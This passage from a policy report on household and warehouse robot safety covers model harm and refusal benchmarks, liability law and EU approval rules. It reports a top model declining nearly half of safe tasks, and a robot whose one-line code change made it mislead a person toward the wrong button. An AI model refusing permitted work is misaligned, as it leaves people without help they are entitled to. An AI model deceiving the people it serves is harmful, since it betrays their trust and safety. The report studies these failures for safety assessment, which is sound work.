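Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language-action models working without a reasoning model, and these almost never declined a task. Most caused little harm, but only because they were bad at the tasks. When the researchers trained one model, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations with similar objects, it became more capable and its rate of harm rose from 19.0% to 34.6%. A robot that seems safe only because it performs tasks badly may therefore become more dangerous after an update.

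A robot that refused everything would also be a failure. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks in which the right response might be to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, take precautions, correct a mistake or call a person. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the response, the reason and the next step all right in 56.1% of single-image tasks and 61.5% of tasks with a series of images. It never simply went ahead when the aim of the task was harmful, but it did something other than go ahead in 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks.

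Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record on harmful aims is consistent with the results in the table. Cui and colleagues asked for a written decision, and a plainly harmful aim is easier to recognise than an ordinary request in a dangerous scene.

### Simulating the outcome first

A robot could instead use an internal model of the world to predict the consequences of each possible action before it moves, and block the unsafe ones. Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, argued for this in Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013).

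Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a simple version, which they called an ethical layer. They used two humanoids, each 60 cm tall. One played a person walking towards one of two buttons, without knowing which brought a reward and which a penalty. The other was an assistant that knew. About once a second, the assistant's ethical layer went through these steps:

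1. It listed five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point at either button.
2. It simulated each option, on the assumption that the person would keep going in the same direction unless the assistant pointed elsewhere or got in the way.
3. It scored each outcome from 0 to 1 by how far the person ended up from the wrong button. Standing on that button scored 0.08, and standing a metre away scored almost 1.
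4. If the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2, it made the assistant take the best option.

When the "person" headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms towards the right one.

This works with two buttons because an engineer can write down everything that matters. In a kitchen, the simulation would have to include the possibility that a sleeping toddler will wake up and find the pills. General models can supply much of that knowledge, since most of them label a hazardous instruction as risky when asked. An engineer could therefore have the model check whether the instruction is risky as a separate step before every task, and block the task if it is. Telling the models to write down some reasoning before they acted made no real difference in Chang and colleagues' tests. A separate check may do better, though it could also block many harmless tasks.

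Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of the assistant's code. One version of the change made the robot go for the reward itself, and another made it point the person to the wrong button. It could mislead the person because a robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them.

In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield drew three objections from this experiment:

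- A dishonest manufacturer could build in behaviour that exploits its customers. No technical measure prevents this, although the damage to its reputation if someone finds out may deter it.
- If users or technicians can adjust the ethical settings, one of them may choose dangerous ones, by mistake or on purpose. Winfield's remedy is to make the settings impossible to adjust.
- Hackers could change the rules, perhaps for a whole fleet at once. Winfield considers this the most serious risk, and doubts that encryption would stop the most determined attackers.

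In 2013 Winfield thought the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the hazards, but by 2018 he seriously doubted whether safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all.

The original case for building robots with ethical rules was that the alternative is a robot that takes no account of whether it harms anyone. That case has become stronger since 2018, because Winfield's objections assume that engineers can leave out the dangerous ability. They can't do that with a general model, which contains knowledge of what pills do to a toddler whether or not anyone gives it rules. Leaving out the rules would therefore remove the protection and keep most of the danger. The objections are still good reasons to control who can edit the rules, especially when a robot's constitution is a page of ordinary text. Refusals protect people mainly against honest mistakes, because a determined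 user can overcome them.

### What a high score is worth

Parada writes that the newest robots can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. If a home robot does 20 such tasks a day, with 200 decisions in each, it makes 4,000 decisions a day. If the obvious next step is dangerous in one out of every 1,000 decisions, perhaps because a child has just come in, the robot will face four dangerous moments a day.

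If the model handles 99% of them correctly, it makes a dangerous mistake every 25 days, or about 15 times a year. If one mistake in 100 injures somebody, each household can expect an injury about once every seven years. A fleet in 10,000 homes would injure about 1,460 people a year, or four a day. At Gemini 4 Argon's 23.8% rate of harm, a household's robot would make a dangerous mistake nearly every day.

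To keep the fleet to ten injuries a year, the model would have to handle 99.993% of the dangerous moments correctly. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 44,000 hazardous test scenes without a failure. *Look Before You Jump In* has 91 hazardous scenes, and passing all of them would show only that a model's failure rate in similar scenes is probably below 3.3%.

These results may not carry over to real homes. The simulator does not model heat or breakage, so Chang and colleagues counted any dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner, as harm. They also chose the scenes to cover many kinds of hazard, and nobody knows how often each kind occurs in a home. A low score is therefore enough to reject a robot for work near children, but a high score justifies only a supervised trial. Task-completion scores cannot replace these safety scores. *When the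 World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that robot controllers with success rates above 90% still did something unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because each has holes but together they stop most accidents. However, limits on force and distance can't stop a robot from following a harmful instruction to hand someone a bottle of pills, and neither can run-time monitors that only detect collisions. The remaining safeguards are the model's judgement and whatever precautions people take.

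Simple precautions can limit the harm a robot does by following harmful instructions. A family can lock up its medicines and cleaning products, and a manufacturer can build a gripper that cannot open the cupboard. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show a general-purpose model to be safe everywhere, it may be better to approve robots for particular settings. A shop robot that can fetch only 30 approved products, none of them sharp, hot or poisonous, has few ways to do such harm even if its model never refuses an instruction.

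## Who answers for an injury

Safeguards never remove all risk, so anyone who approves enough robots will eventually face someone hurt by one of them. The injured person may want money, an explanation and somebody to blame. If injuries caused by a learned controller fall into a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed, it might be wrong to put such a robot near people, however rarely it hurts them.

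### Why there may be nobody to blame

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with machines that do not learn. The maker of such a machine passes control to the user by supplying instructions that describe what it will do in normal use. Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

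A machine that learns fits neither case. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that tries different gaits and learns that galloping uses less power. While galloping, it collides with a small child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents did not ask for it.

The argument against using such machines near people runs like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for an injury only if they had enough control over what caused it.
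2. Learning takes control of a robot's movements away from both its maker and its user.
3. It makes no sense to blame the robot.
4. So if a robot injures someone through a movement it has learned, nobody is fairly to blame.
5. It is wrong to put a machine near people if nobody would fairly be to blame for the injuries it causes.

It follows that robots with learned controllers should not work near people.

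Matthias defines control as knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between different actions. The maker of a learning machine lacks this knowledge because nobody can read what a trained network has stored. If the machine learns by trial and error, the maker also has to let it make mistakes so that it can improve. The user cannot step in if the machine reacts faster than a person or has better information. Matthias thinks good statistics don't help either, because even if 97% of lifts run almost as well as possible, that does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors.

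The second premise is most convincing for a robot that keeps learning in someone's home. If a controller changes only when the company retrains it, the company chooses the data, tests the finished version and decides when to release it, so it has much more control than the maker of the galloping dog.

Matthias stops at the fourth step and considers it unrealistic to give up learning machines. Robert Sparrow takes the fifth step in *Killer Robots* (2007), arguing that using autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

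### Who had control, and of what

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, rejects the second premise, arguing that today's robots do not act on their own. People set the robots' goals, watch how they perform, and stop or update them if the results are poor. Nyholm compares this to an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult supervises it, so we blame the adult.

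Supervisors have more control over a robot's behaviour from week to week than over any single movement. A shift manager cannot press a stop button fast enough to prevent a swing that lasts half a second. But a robot may have many near misses before the first injury, and a manager who knew about dozens of them and left the robot running is easy to blame. If the first dangerous swing breaks a packer's wrist, it is much harder to blame the manager for poor supervision.

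Nyholm accepts that there would be a real gap if people lost control of a robot they could neither stop nor update.

Another reply rejects the first premise. People who choose to expose others to an unpredictable machine can be to blame for that choice, even if they have no control over what the machine does next. In Nyholm's example, someone who uses a device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and unpredictable, is responsible for the harm it causes. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a footnote, which says that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but sets it aside as a different point. It is the main point for a robot working beside a packer, because the moral case against such robots is about exposing people to danger.

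This reply puts the blame in the right place, but it has an awkward consequence. Suppose two restaurants buy the same serving robot, neither owner checks its route, and one of the robots hits a child. The owners were equally careless, and it was only luck that one robot hit a child and the other didn't. Even if they had taken every reasonable precaution, including checking the route, the child might still have been hurt, and perhaps nobody would have been to blame.

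Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that there is a gap. This also amounts to rejecting the first premise, because Tigard treats responsibility as a flexible practice with several parts. We can attribute an act to someone, hold them to account for it, or ask them to explain it. A manufacturer that could not have foreseen a swing may still owe the packer an explanation and a corrected controller.

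Kiener (2025) rejects the fourth step and argues that the problem is "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the same harm. That is a fair description of a warehouse, where the supplier of the training data, the manufacturer, the employer and the shift manager have all contributed. Nyholm thinks the hardest question is which of the people involved is most responsible, and suggests questions for finding out. For a warehouse robot, the answers might be these:

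| Question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Who supervises the robot? | The shift manager |
| Who can start, take over or stop it? | The shift manager, and any worker near a stop button |
| Whose preferences determine how it moves? | The manufacturer's, within the speed limits the employer sets |
| Who is best placed to observe what it does? | The workers beside it, and the manufacturer if it receives the logs |
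| Who understands in outline how it works? | The manufacturer |

A packer appears in two of the answers, but only as someone who can see the robot and might reach a button. That is a poor reason to blame the packer for an injury, especially if the employer never gave packers the authority to stop the line.

Even if there were a responsibility gap, using the robot might not be wrong. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher rejects the idea behind the fifth premise. He argues that some gaps are welcome because people sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, and a machine could relieve them of the burden of choosing. This argument hardly applies to a robot that breaks a packer's wrist, because nobody faced such a choice.

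A plainer objection to the fifth premise is that people already accept activities in which an injury may be nobody's fault. A bus driver with no history of illness may have a heart attack at the wheel, and we do not conclude that it is wrong to run buses. We do expect the bus company to explain what happened and the victims to receive compensation. We can reasonably expect the same when a robot injures someone, and the law can provide much of it even if nobody is to blame.

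### Compensation without blame

Compensation settles who pays for an injury, but not whether anyone is to blame for acting badly. In the United States, for example, workers' compensation generally covers an employee's injury without proof that the employer was careless. A customer hurt by the same robot would usually have to sue.

In March 2024, a serving robot at a restaurant in Chaozhou, southern China, knocked over a running child under four and cut the child's left eyebrow. 方 reports that the restaurant paid part of the medical costs and waived the bill. The family sued for more than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant said staff had repeatedly asked the mother to watch the child. The court found that the restaurant had not proved it met its duty to keep customers safe, and that the child's guardian was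 also at fault. It ordered the restaurant to bear half the loss.

The reported reasons for the ruling do not depend on why the robot failed to avoid the child. Chinese law requires restaurants, shops and stations to protect people on their premises, and a restaurant can fail in this duty whatever its robot's software does. The court could therefore fault how people ran the room and watched the child without solving Matthias's puzzle. The family still had to bear half the loss, even though a three-year-old cannot be expected to keep clear of a robot.

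Under the same law, a third person who causes the harm pays first, and the business makes up a share only if it failed in its own duty. This could matter in the case of the girl in Wuhan, whose family says another child was operating the robot dog.

China's Supreme People's Court has since given judges national guidance, in an opinion published on 7 September 2026. The opinion makes fault the general rule, so an injured person normally has to show that somebody was careless. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the AI is, how much harm it could do, what its developers did or could have done to prevent it, and how far the user could foresee and control the result. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the opinion creates no new law but carries great practical authority, and that it never treats the AI itself as responsible.

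The factor of foresight and control resembles Matthias's first premise. A restaurant could argue that it was not at fault because nobody could have predicted what the robot did. The other factors limit this defence, because the more autonomous and dangerous a robot is, the more careful its owner should have been about letting it operate among children.

According to Zhao, the court chose fault as the general rule because heavier liability might discourage innovation while the industry is young. One drawback is that people injured by a robot generally have no claim if nobody was careless. Defective products are an exception. The opinion confirms that makers and sellers of defective AI products are liable, and under Chinese law a maker cannot avoid liability simply by showing that it took care.

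The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. According to Singh's *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?* (2026), the directive counts AI systems as products and does not require the victim to prove negligence. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that develops through machine learning after the sale, or for failing to update the software. Under these rules, the maker of Matthias's galloping dog would probably have to pay for the child's injuries, even if the maker was not at fault.

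The victim must still show that the robot was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. If a child runs into a robot that brakes as hard as any robot could, the robot may not be defective, in which case the maker owes nothing. A manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. If a learned controller makes a mistake that testing missed, the courts will have to decide whether anyone could have discovered it.

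A tax or an insurance scheme can compensate victims, but it cannot make anyone blameworthy, and some victims will want someone punished. Nyholm describes what Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for an injury but nobody deserves punishment. If nobody acted badly, the law should not satisfy that wish, because it could do so only by punishing an innocent person.

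### The company holds the logs

In 2023, a 73-year-old parking attendant at Arizona State University waited for a food delivery robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her onto her back, then reversed into her again as she lay on the ground, according to the police report described in *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (Carey, 2026). She had a four-inch cut near her elbow, and later complained of back pain and had trouble walking. The robot's owner, Starship Technologies, gave the police its video and asked for her contact details so it could send her insurance information and "promo codes".

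She is now suing Starship, alleging that the robot was defective and still in testing, and that an employee who was supposed to monitor it failed to control it. Starship blames her negligence, earlier injuries and a third party, and argues that she must prove the company breached any duty.

The video shows that the robot reversed but probably not why, as with the accidents in China. She would need the robot's internal records, which the company holds, to learn whether the sensors, the software or the employee monitoring the robot was at fault. The law professor Zheng Fei, whom 方 quotes, warns that this makes it hard for victims to prove cause and fault.

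Some courts can order a company to hand over its records. The Chinese opinion lets people ask the court to collect evidence they cannot obtain themselves. Liu Xi (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* that, for road accidents, the opinion says courts may require whoever controls a vehicle's data to provide true and complete records of what its automated systems did. The EU directive lets a court order disclosure once a victim has presented a plausible claim, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

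Disclosure is useful only if someone kept a record. Suppose robots of the same model injure ten people. A fault in the robot caused four of the injuries and people's own mistakes caused the other six, but no evidence shows which were which. If each victim has to prove that the robot was at fault, none of them receives anything, but if the company has to prove that the robot was not at fault, it pays all ten. With good records, the company would pay only the four people injured because of the fault.

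Shifting the burden of proof to the company overcompensates some people, but it also gives the company a strong reason to keep records. The burden should fall on whoever controls the data. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher quoted by Liu Xi, argues that the better-informed party should carry more of it, and notes that carmakers could use the same data to prove a driver's fault. A small restaurant may have no access to its serving robot's logs, so making the restaurant explain the robot's movements would only pass the victim's problem on to the restaurant.

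### Recorders and insurance

A law can also require every robot to carry a recorder. In 2017 the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders. A rule in Hangzhou, in force since May 2026, encourages companies to give robots a code and to record their manufacture, sale, maintenance and scrapping, according to 方. Those records would help to find every robot with a faulty part, but they would not explain why a robot made a particular swing.

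Investigators can explain why a robot swung only if its recorder stored what the sensors registered, any instruction the robot received, the controller's commands, the state of the safety functions and the software version. Storing this data need not be expensive. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and each picture takes up 0.1 megabytes, the last ten minutes fill only 1.8 gigabytes. The recorder can keep overwriting the oldest pictures until someone presses the emergency stop or the robot hits something.

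With such a record, engineers can feed the same pictures to the same version of the controller and see whether it makes the same movement. Then they can change one detail at a time, such as the colour of a worker's glove, until the movement changes. Some controllers use random numbers to choose a movement, so the recorder has to save those too. Matthias's account of unreadable networks leaves out such tests. They may be enough to tell the packer what went wrong and to check whether an update has fixed it, though they will not fully explain what the network learned.

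If only the company controls the recorder, the victim has little protection, because the company could lose or edit the file. An independent body could hold a copy. It should allow the footage to be used only for accidents and near misses, so that managers cannot use it to monitor how fast people work.

Compulsory insurance addresses the separate risk that the responsible company cannot pay. Carey reports that Arizona already requires operators of delivery robots to carry liability insurance. Singh cites a proposal, in an analysis for the European Parliament, to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability for operators, who would pay for injuries even if they had not been careless. The reasoning is that operators can best manage the day-to-day risk because they choose where the robot works and when to maintain it.

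Insurance also spreads the cost of bad luck. Nyholm describes a proposal by the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who point out that everyone who uses a self-driving car imposes a similar risk, though only a few of the cars hurt anyone. They suggest that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. The two restaurant owners with the same serving robot would then pay the same premium.

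The premium is hard to set. Suppose 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year beside people and cause one serious injury per million hours. That makes 20 injuries a year. If each costs $200,000, the insurer needs $400 a year per robot, plus its own expenses. But 65,000 hours in a shared space without a serious injury would only rule out rates above about 46 per million hours, and at that rate the insurer would need $18,400 per robot. An insurer with so little evidence may charge far too much, charge far too little, or refuse to insure. It therefore has its own reasons to ask for recorders and reports of near misses, and to charge careful owners less. Insurance still protects victims if every owner pays the same whatever happens, but the owners then have less reason to be careful.

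### What to establish before the robot starts work

Whoever judges a proposed deployment can settle most of these questions in advance, separately from any rules that apply before the robot goes on sale. They should require the deployer to state in writing:

- who decided that the robot may work there, and who can withdraw it the same day
- who watches it on each shift, what they can see, and which movements are too fast for them to stop
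- which injuries and near misses the manufacturer knows about at every site, and which version of the controller was running
- who can change the controller or the safety settings, and who has to approve the change
- what the recorder stores and for how long, and how an injured person can get a copy even if the company objects
- how much the insurance pays for one severe injury, whether it covers visitors, and whether it pays when nobody was careless
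- what the manufacturer, the installer and the employer have agreed about who pays, so that they need not fight over it in court as Litton and Ford did

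## Legal approval and release in stages

A robot has to meet product-safety law before its manufacturer can sell it. In the European Union, the manufacturer of a robot with a learned controller can often approve it without outside review. An outside body has to check the robot only if learned software performs a safety function, such as stopping the robot when someone comes near. So an assessor who knows that a robot is legal to sell still has to decide where to use it first, how to widen its use and when to stop.

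### What European law requires before sale

From 20 January 2027, new robots sold in the EU must meet *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The manufacturer must first remove hazards where it can, then guard against those that remain, and then tell users about the residual risk. The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the finished machine meets the requirements.

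Several duties concern "self-evolving behaviour", the regulation's undefined term for behaviour that develops through machine learning:

- The control system must keep the robot within a defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the robot at all times.
- The risk assessment must cover the ways in which the manufacturer intends the robot's behaviour to develop after sale.
- Where relevant, the robot must tell its operators, in a form they can understand, what it is about to do and why.

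The limit on task and space suits a learned controller because, like a force limit, it doesn't require anyone to predict each movement. But Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and keep changing those decisions. The limit is meaningful when the task is as specific as "carry bins between these two racks", but a task like "help around the house" rules out almost nothing.

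The duty to keep records covers only software that performs a safety function. This software must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year in case the authorities ask for it. A learned controller with no safety function is not covered. If a robot arm swung at a worker and the emergency stop did not trigger, the manufacturer could therefore have to record why the stop did not trigger, but not why the arm swung.

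A two-legged humanoid that loses power in mid-step fails two of the regulation's requirements: that machines be stable enough not to fall over, and that a power failure not create a hazard. But if the state of the art doesn't allow a machine to meet every objective, the regulation requires the manufacturer only to come as close as possible. A humanoid with a CE mark may therefore still fall on someone.

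Other duties cover harm that a machine can cause without touching anyone. Designers must reduce psychological stress to the minimum possible and take into account the principle that a machine should not set the pace of work. This principle matters in robotic warehouses, where minor injuries rose most in the busiest periods.

The regulation also exempts specific equipment for amusement parks, which may include some robots built for shows. Exhibitors at trade fairs may demonstrate a robot that does not comply, as long as they post a sign saying so and protect the people present. In its explanation of this rule, the European Union states that such displays would not present any safety risk, but a visitor's ankle was cut at the Shenzhen trade fair in 2016.

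### Which parts an outside body must check

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions, which may require a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has approved for the purpose. Products in Part A of the list always require one. They include safety components with self-evolving behaviour and machines with such systems built in, though for these machines only the built-in system needs the outside check. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), manufacturers can approve Part B products themselves if they fully apply European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body too.

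| Part of a warehouse robot | Outside check under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| Learned controller that chooses how to grip a bin and has no safety function | Not required |
| Learned detector that stops the robot when a person comes near | Always required, if the detector counts as self-evolving |
| Separately sold laser scanner that does the same job without machine learning | Required only if the manufacturer does not fully apply suitable standards |

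It makes sense to check the safeguard most strictly, because a good safeguard protects people whatever the controller does. But the rule works only if the safeguard covers every way the controller can hurt someone. If the controller makes the robot place a bottle of pills beside a toddler, this doesn't trigger a stop, and the rule doesn't require anyone outside the company to have examined the controller.

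A notified body also needs a way to test learned software. In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the journal of Germany's accident insurers, Beckers (2025) explains that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that an AI safety function is safe, because a tiny change in conditions can greatly change the function's decision. For now, Beckers suggests using AI for assistance functions, which add to safeguards that are sufficient on their own.

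That is good advice, but it gives manufacturers a reason to call a detector "assistance" even when people depend on it. An assessor can treat the detector as assistance if the other safeguards would keep the risk within the chosen limit with it switched off.

### Whether a model frozen after training counts

Companies usually train a network, freeze its settings and install the same version in every robot. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether such a network has self-evolving behaviour, and so about whether a notified body must check it.

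The argument that a frozen network is exempt starts from the regulation's preamble, which exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network can no longer learn, and it does not change after testing, whereas a network that keeps learning may behave differently a month later.

The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* takes the opposite view. Its working definition covers any software that relies on generalisations from data, whether the training happens before or during use. Cristal Standards (2025) likewise argues that the legal test is what the software can do rather than when it learned to do it. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the question, since the institute's certification arm is a notified body and the Cristal Standards article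 advertises services for meeting the regulation.

Their reading is still more convincing. The preamble justifies outside checks by citing features of learned systems such as opacity and dependence on data, and freezing a network changes neither. A frozen detector can still miss a worker who crouches behind a pallet, and nobody can find the mistake by reading the code. The detector also was not programmed only to execute a set function, so it does not clearly meet the second half of the exemption.

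Gorenflos López (2025) treats the question as open in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA. The presentation describes many gradations between the two extremes and suggests that the official guide to the regulation might settle the question. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the experts writing the official guide had approved chapters on cybersecurity, seat belts, vibration and power lines by November 2026, but had not agreed on the one about AI safety functions. Even if they do agree, the official guide will not be binding, so a court may have to decide.

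The dispute matters less for devices that detect people and are sold separately. These are also on the Part B list, so the manufacturer needs a notified body until suitable standards for AI exist, even if frozen networks do not count as self-evolving. The dispute matters more for a learned safeguard built into the robot, such as a monitor that senses a coming fall and makes a humanoid sit down, because the manufacturer may be able to approve it without a notified body if a frozen network does not count. An assessor should ask for an outside check either way.

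### Why machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Originally, a learned safety component that needed assessment by a notified body would have had to meet both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

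The lawmakers did this because they thought that the two laws might overlap and that machinery needed a simpler framework of its own. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that, in practice, a manufacturer should not have to assess its AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. The new requirements must give protection consistent with the AI Act. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their systems comply.

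The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that the change leaves workers without firm legal protection until the new requirements arrive. Its example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, and which keeps no record that could explain the failure. The Confederation argues that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one, and that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. It wants a timetable and a part in drafting the new requirements.

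The loss of protection before August 2028 is smaller than the unions suggest. The high-risk requirements for products were not due to apply until August 2027, and the same regulation postponed them to August 2028 for other products too. The Machinery Regulation's own duties, including those on self-evolving behaviour, will apply in the meantime.

The unions have a stronger argument about what happens if the Commission is late. The requirements take effect automatically in August 2028 for products still under the AI Act, but the Commission must first write them for machinery. The machinery requirements are to include quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, which matter a great deal for robots that change with each software update.

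The unions also fear a narrow definition of "safety component". Under the 2026 regulation, an AI system performs a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for "user assistance" or convenience. The forklift's brake should count because it is meant to prevent collisions, but the definition gives companies another reason to describe safeguards as assistance.

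### China, the United States and the home

Chinese rules provide more for tracing robots than for approving them. Hangzhou's 2026 rules on embodied robots, in which AI acts through a physical body, encourage companies to keep records that help find faulty parts, but these records don't show whether a robot is safe. A national guide to humanoid standards is still a draft. Such guides usually set out which standards experts should write, so an assessor would still have to wait for the standards.

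In the United States, no federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before an employer puts it to work. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but it does have a rule on cutting the power before maintenance, which is when most of the recorded robot deaths happened. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 also requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious injury. This general duty is less useful against a new kind of mistake by a learned controller, because an employer can argue that nobody had recognized the hazard.

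OSHA's rules do not protect a family at home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of consumer products, and companies must report dangerous defects, but the commission does not approve most products before sale. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems, but it too would help only after an injury.

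European law may also protect people less at home than at work. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if other EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them. Its preamble gives the example of a washing machine with Wi-Fi. The regulation does not define "household appliance", so it is unclear whether a humanoid that does housework is one. If it is, the duties on self-evolving behaviour would not apply to a humanoid for home use, even if they applied to the same model in a warehouse.

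ISO is revising its international standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, which Jae-Seong Lee criticises for setting no limits or tests. Without them, two manufacturers could allow very different forces when a robot bumps into a child, and both could claim to have followed the standard. An assessor should therefore ask for the forces and the test results rather than a statement of compliance.

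### Treating release as an experiment

Even a careful manufacturer will not discover every hazard before people start using a robot. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), concludes that introducing such a technology is an experiment on society, and that people should judge it by conditions like those for experiments on human subjects. He lists 16. These matter most for robots:

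- There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks.
- The people running the experiment contain the risks, monitor them, and are able and willing to stop.
- They increase the scale deliberately, so that mistakes stay small and they learn from each step.
- The people exposed know about the experiment, can influence it and can withdraw.
- Vulnerable people stay out of it, get extra protection, or benefit from it especially.
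- The risks and benefits are fairly distributed, and harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated.

Companies need to increase the number of robots in stages because an undiscovered fault injures people more often in a larger fleet. Suppose a fault injures someone once in 10,000 hours, and each robot works 2,000 hours a year. Ten robots would injure two people a year, while ten thousand would injure 2,000 a year, or about 38 a week, and the company might need several weeks to find the cause.

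Small trials can find common faults but can't prove that rare ones are absent. By the 3/n rule, 5,000 hours without an injury rule out only injury rates above about six in 10,000 hours.

Agility plans to take its robots from factories towards homes. This order is sensible because trained adults in factories can keep their distance, report problems and agree to the risk. But using the robots in one setting tests only some of what they will need in the next.

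| Stage | Who is near | What to learn before going further |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a barrier | Nobody within reach | How often the robot falls, drops its load or would have hit a dummy |
| Shared aisle, at a distance | A few trained volunteers and a supervisor | Whether the robot detects everyone and stops in time |
| Ordinary shifts | All trained staff | How often near misses happen when people are tired or in a hurry |
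| Public place | Untrained adults and, later, children, with an attendant | How strangers approach, tease or obstruct the robot |
| Home without children | Adults who have agreed | Which ordinary requests turn out to be dangerous |

A home with a small child would come after all of these. A company could use ten million hours in warehouses as evidence about falls on a flat floor or worn joints, but not as evidence that its robot is safe around a toddler, because no toddlers would have been present.

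The assessor should change as little as possible at each step. If a company moves its robot from a warehouse to a shop, gives it a new hand and retrains its controller in the same week, and near misses double, nobody will know which change caused the increase.

Releasing the robots in this order exposes packers to the early faults so that customers and families can later have a safer product. Under van de Poel's fairness condition, the packers should get something in return.

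### Consultation, near misses and stopping rules

Since 1989, EU law has required employers to consult workers or their representatives about how new technology will affect their health and safety. Consultation is also an easy way to find hazards. Packers know which aisle people use as a short cut, who kneels to read the lowest labels, and what happens when the scanner jams near the end of a shift. An employer should ask them before fixing the robot's route, and again after the first week of the trial.

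Workers will report near misses only if reporting does not get them into trouble. The robot's records may also contain an abrupt stop that nobody mentioned. When the European Commission considers which machines need outside checks, it must take serious "close calls" into account as well as accidents. But a Commission study of machinery accidents had to leave out the European database that includes injuries at home, because the data were not compatible. And member states have to supply data on accidents and close calls only every five years, which is far too slow for a robot that gets new software every month, so a company's own reports are the only ones likely to arrive in time.

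Before the trial starts, the assessor should write down what would end it. Some events should stop every robot of the same model at once, such as a serious injury, a fall towards a person, or a failure to detect a person. For more frequent events, the assessor can set a limit on how many are allowed. Suppose the assessor accepts one dangerous movement per 1,000 hours, all of which the safeguards should catch, and plans a trial of 5,000 hours. About five such movements would be expected. If the rule is to stop at the eleventh, the trial has only a 1.4% chance of being stopped when the true rate equals the accepted rate, and an 88% chance when it is three times as high.

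It is important to choose in advance how many dangerous movements will stop the trial. Otherwise, after twelve, a manager with a delivery deadline may blame one on a visitor, another on bad lighting and a third on a badly stacked bin, and continue the trial because only nine are left. These explanations may be true, but the movements should still count because visitors, bad lighting and badly stacked bins are normal in a warehouse.

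Somebody also needs the authority to apply the rule. If only the project manager can stop the trial, the person with the most to lose from a delay makes the decision. A safety representative should be able to stop it too, and only someone outside the project should be able to restart it.

### After a software update

European law requires a new assessment for an update only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that adds a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes new protective measures necessary. KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, describes this more simply as a change after which the machine's existing safety technology is no longer sufficient.

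A manufacturer that plans monthly updates from the start must consider them in its original risk assessment. But an update that it planned is not a substantial modification, even if the new controller turns out to swing the arm towards people more often. An employer should therefore set its own rule for how much of the approval to repeat:

- If an update changes a safety function or a limit on speed, force or space, the robot goes back behind the barrier.
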